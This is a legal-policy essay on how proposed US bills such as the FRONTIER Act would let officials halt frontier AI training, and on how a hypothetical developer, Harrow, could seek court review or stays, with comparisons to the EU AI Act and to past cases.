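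*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, proposes that Congress itself pause advanced AI development until a new agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models, so nobody would need to issue a halt order. Developers could not object to the lack of a comment period or hearing, because Congress owes neither when it legislates. They could still argue that the ban is too vague, because it covers systems that match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks" and people who break it could spend 20 years in prison.

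If a bill creates a halt power without saying how courts review it, Harrow could sue in a district court under the ordinary rules on injunctions and stays.

The bills have moved slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One long-running dispute is whether federal law should override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would also have overridden them. In a letter published two days later by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition urged senators to set binding federal standards and let states go further. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three leading bills (MONITOR, SAFE AI and the revised FRONTIER Act) would override stronger state laws.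 That removes one obstacle, though only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties.

### How the FRONTIER Act would treat Harrow

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a full procedure for emergency orders. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so the power expressly covers training. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

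Harrow's test result seems to fit, but the definitions leave Harrow two arguments. First, the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and Harrow's model is only half-trained. If each of its 50,000 chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run passes that threshold after about 58 days. A judge might still read the bill to cover a halt before then, since it expressly mentions development. Second, Harrow could argue that other models on sale already give the same help. The weapon clause covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", but a separate exclusion covers information that people can find from a source "other than a foundation model". Commerce would say the exclusion shows that Congress did not want one dangerous model to excuse another. Anthropic relied on this kind of comparison with other models in June, so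 Congress should settle the point.

The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which binds the developer once served and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why the danger is too close to wait. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, Commerce must hand over everything it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding.

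For most claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. Suppose Harrow asks for its hearing on the day after the halt and the Secretary uses all 30 days. Harrow can sue on day 31, in the federal district court in Washington, and the judge then has 10 days to set a schedule. By day 41 Harrow would have spent $123 million on chip rental and might only then learn the date of its first hearing in court. In the eleven successful cases since 2020, the median challenger had its injunction by day 18. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse and never issues a final one, Harrow may get no review.

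The bill also restricts stays after a final order. A judge may suspend the order only if the judge determines that it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Harrow could not get a stay by showing that it would probably succeed and was losing $3 million a day. The government could no longer defeat a stay request on the balance of harms alone, as it did in Washington in April, but it would hardly need to because the standard for a stay would be so high.

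Developers would get one large benefit in return, because the emergency section would be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official tried to use another statute, the developer could sue immediately. Had that been the law in June, Anthropic could have argued that the export letter was unenforceable, since officials had defended it by citing a possible cyber weapon. Officials might try to avoid this limit by saying they were worried only about foreign access.

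### The European comparison

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where that is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026. It must normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond, but in an urgent case it can act first and hear the provider as soon as possible afterward. The power covers the supply of models in Europe, so the Commission could keep Harrow's finished model out but could not easily stop a run in Texas.

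A provider can challenge the measure in the EU's General Court, but suing does not suspend it. The court's president can suspend it only if the provider has a plausible case, the provider would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and the balance of interests favors the provider. Lost money seldom counts as such harm unless it threatens the company's survival or would permanently change its place in the market.

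Amazon used this procedure in July 2023 to challenge a duty under another EU law to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site. The president suspended the duty in September. In March 2024 the vice-president of the EU's highest court reversed him. The vice-president accepted that Amazon had an arguable case and would probably suffer irreparable harm, but thought the public interest in applying the law mattered more. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly when it refused Anthropic a stay. A clear statute would probably make such refusals more common in the United States, because a developer could no longer offset a weak position on harm with a strong argument that the government lacked authority.

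### What Congress would have to choose

Congress could require the government to go to a judge before halting an AI system. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan under which an attorney general could ask a court to act after an outside verifier found a product too dangerous to release. This approach would protect developers best, and it could still be quick, since a judge can issue a TRO within hours. But the government would have to persuade the judge before anything stopped, perhaps while it was still collecting evidence, and even a few hours could be too long if a thief was already copying the model.

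If the agency acts first, the order should expire automatically. The 45 days in the July text seem long for an order that no court can review. Two weeks would usually be enough for officials who already have a test result. But scientists might still be repeating the test when the two weeks ended, and the Secretary would then have to let the order lapse on a model that might be dangerous or sign a finding without enough evidence. Congress could allow one short extension if a judge approved it.

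Every deadline also needs a rule for what happens if it is missed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized an OpenAI proposal that would let developers release a model if government evaluators did not finish on time. It warned that the requirement would bind developers only as far as the evaluators could keep up. A halt that lapses when officials miss a deadline has the same problem, because an understaffed agency would miss deadlines and lose its halts. But if the halt continued, officials would have a reason to be late. Letting the halt lapse is probably the better rule, provided that Congress pays for enough staff.

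A technical panel could help both the Secretary and the judge. Congress could appoint a standing group of experts with security clearances and give them 10 days to report on whether the test was sound and what the model adds to existing ones. Many qualified experts have worked for a developer or one of its competitors, so the panel would need strict conflict-of-interest rules. The July text provides for expert panels, but only to advise on licensing the outside verifiers. It also requires a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Officials will also depend on warnings from a developer's own staff, and *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for leaving out the whistleblower protections in an earlier proposal.

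The hardest choice is which standard to set for stays. If judges keep the four factors, a frightening prediction can outweigh a strong legal claim. If they may suspend only an order they have found unlawful, as in the July text, a mistaken halt could last until the end of the case. Congress could instead let a judge suspend an order that probably lacks adequate evidence or probably exceeds the statute, and require the judge to consider conditions such as monitoring before allowing a full restart. Judges applying that test would let some dangerous models restart, a risk Congress would have to accept to give developers any real chance of interim relief.

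Compensation would make mistaken halts fairer, but it would also weaken a developer's case for a stay, because a loss that Harrow could recover from the government would no longer be irreparable. Congress once required the EPA to pay companies and farmers for pesticide stocks they could no longer use after the agency suspended and canceled a product. The bills grew large enough to discourage the agency from acting, and in 1988 Congress ended the automatic payments to manufacturers. A narrower version could cover only documented idle costs, and only if the hearing established that Commerce had lacked adequate evidence. For a 14-day halt, Harrow would receive at most $42 million in chip rental and nothing for customers lost to a rival.

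### Objections and replies

Critics worry that an official could use a clear power to punish a company. Hegseth lost in San Francisco partly because section 3252 did not fit what Anthropic had done. A broad halt statute might not limit a Secretary in that way, and under the July text the Secretary could stop a disfavored company's model for weeks before any court could examine the reasons. The Secretary would not need the agreement of the department's under secretary for AI security.

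Supporters can reply that export-control law already gives officials a power they can abuse. The June letter to Anthropic gave no reasons, whereas the July text requires a stated basis for every order and notice to Congress within three days. It also forbids a second provisional order on the same facts. This reply is convincing only if the new power replaces the old ones, because a bill without an exclusivity clause would give a hostile official another statute to use.

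Another objection to review within days is that no judge can learn in a week whether a half-trained model would help someone make a pathogen. A quick ruling might therefore repeat what the agency had said and make the halt look more carefully examined than it was.

In the first week, a judge can check which version officials tested, when they decided, and whether they considered anything milder than a full halt, all without settling the science. The judges in the offshore wind cases found gaps in the government's reasoning without any special knowledge of radar. Congress could shorten the wait for classified files by requiring Commerce to file its evidence with the court on the day it serves the order. The technical panel could then report before the judge decides whether the halt should continue.

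Congress also has limited power to keep constitutional claims out of court. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court said that barring every court from hearing a constitutional claim would raise a serious constitutional question. Congress can, however, restrict interim relief. During the Second World War, it sent challenges to price controls to a special court and barred that court from suspending the controls while it considered them. The Supreme Court upheld that system in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), reasoning that Congress could choose to protect the public from inflation even if sellers had to obey an invalid price in the meantime. A government defending the July text would rely heavily on *Yakus*, but the wartime controls applied to the whole economy, while a halt order singles out one company.

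The July text still lets courts hear claims that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It does not clearly let them hear a claim that a particular order was retaliation for speech, the kind of claim that won Anthropic its injunction. A judge would probably look for a way to hear such a claim anyway, but the two sides could lose days arguing about whether the judge has the power to hear it.

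Harrow could also sue at once, arguing that the bill's timetable is unconstitutional. Under the mining law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Hodel*, operators got an answer within five days, while this bill could make Harrow wait 31 days for a decision from the same department that had stopped its run. Harrow could perhaps sue in San Francisco, because the text does not clearly confine such claims to Washington. Congress could avoid most of this litigation by letting developers bring any constitutional claim immediately, in one named court, with a first ruling due within a week.
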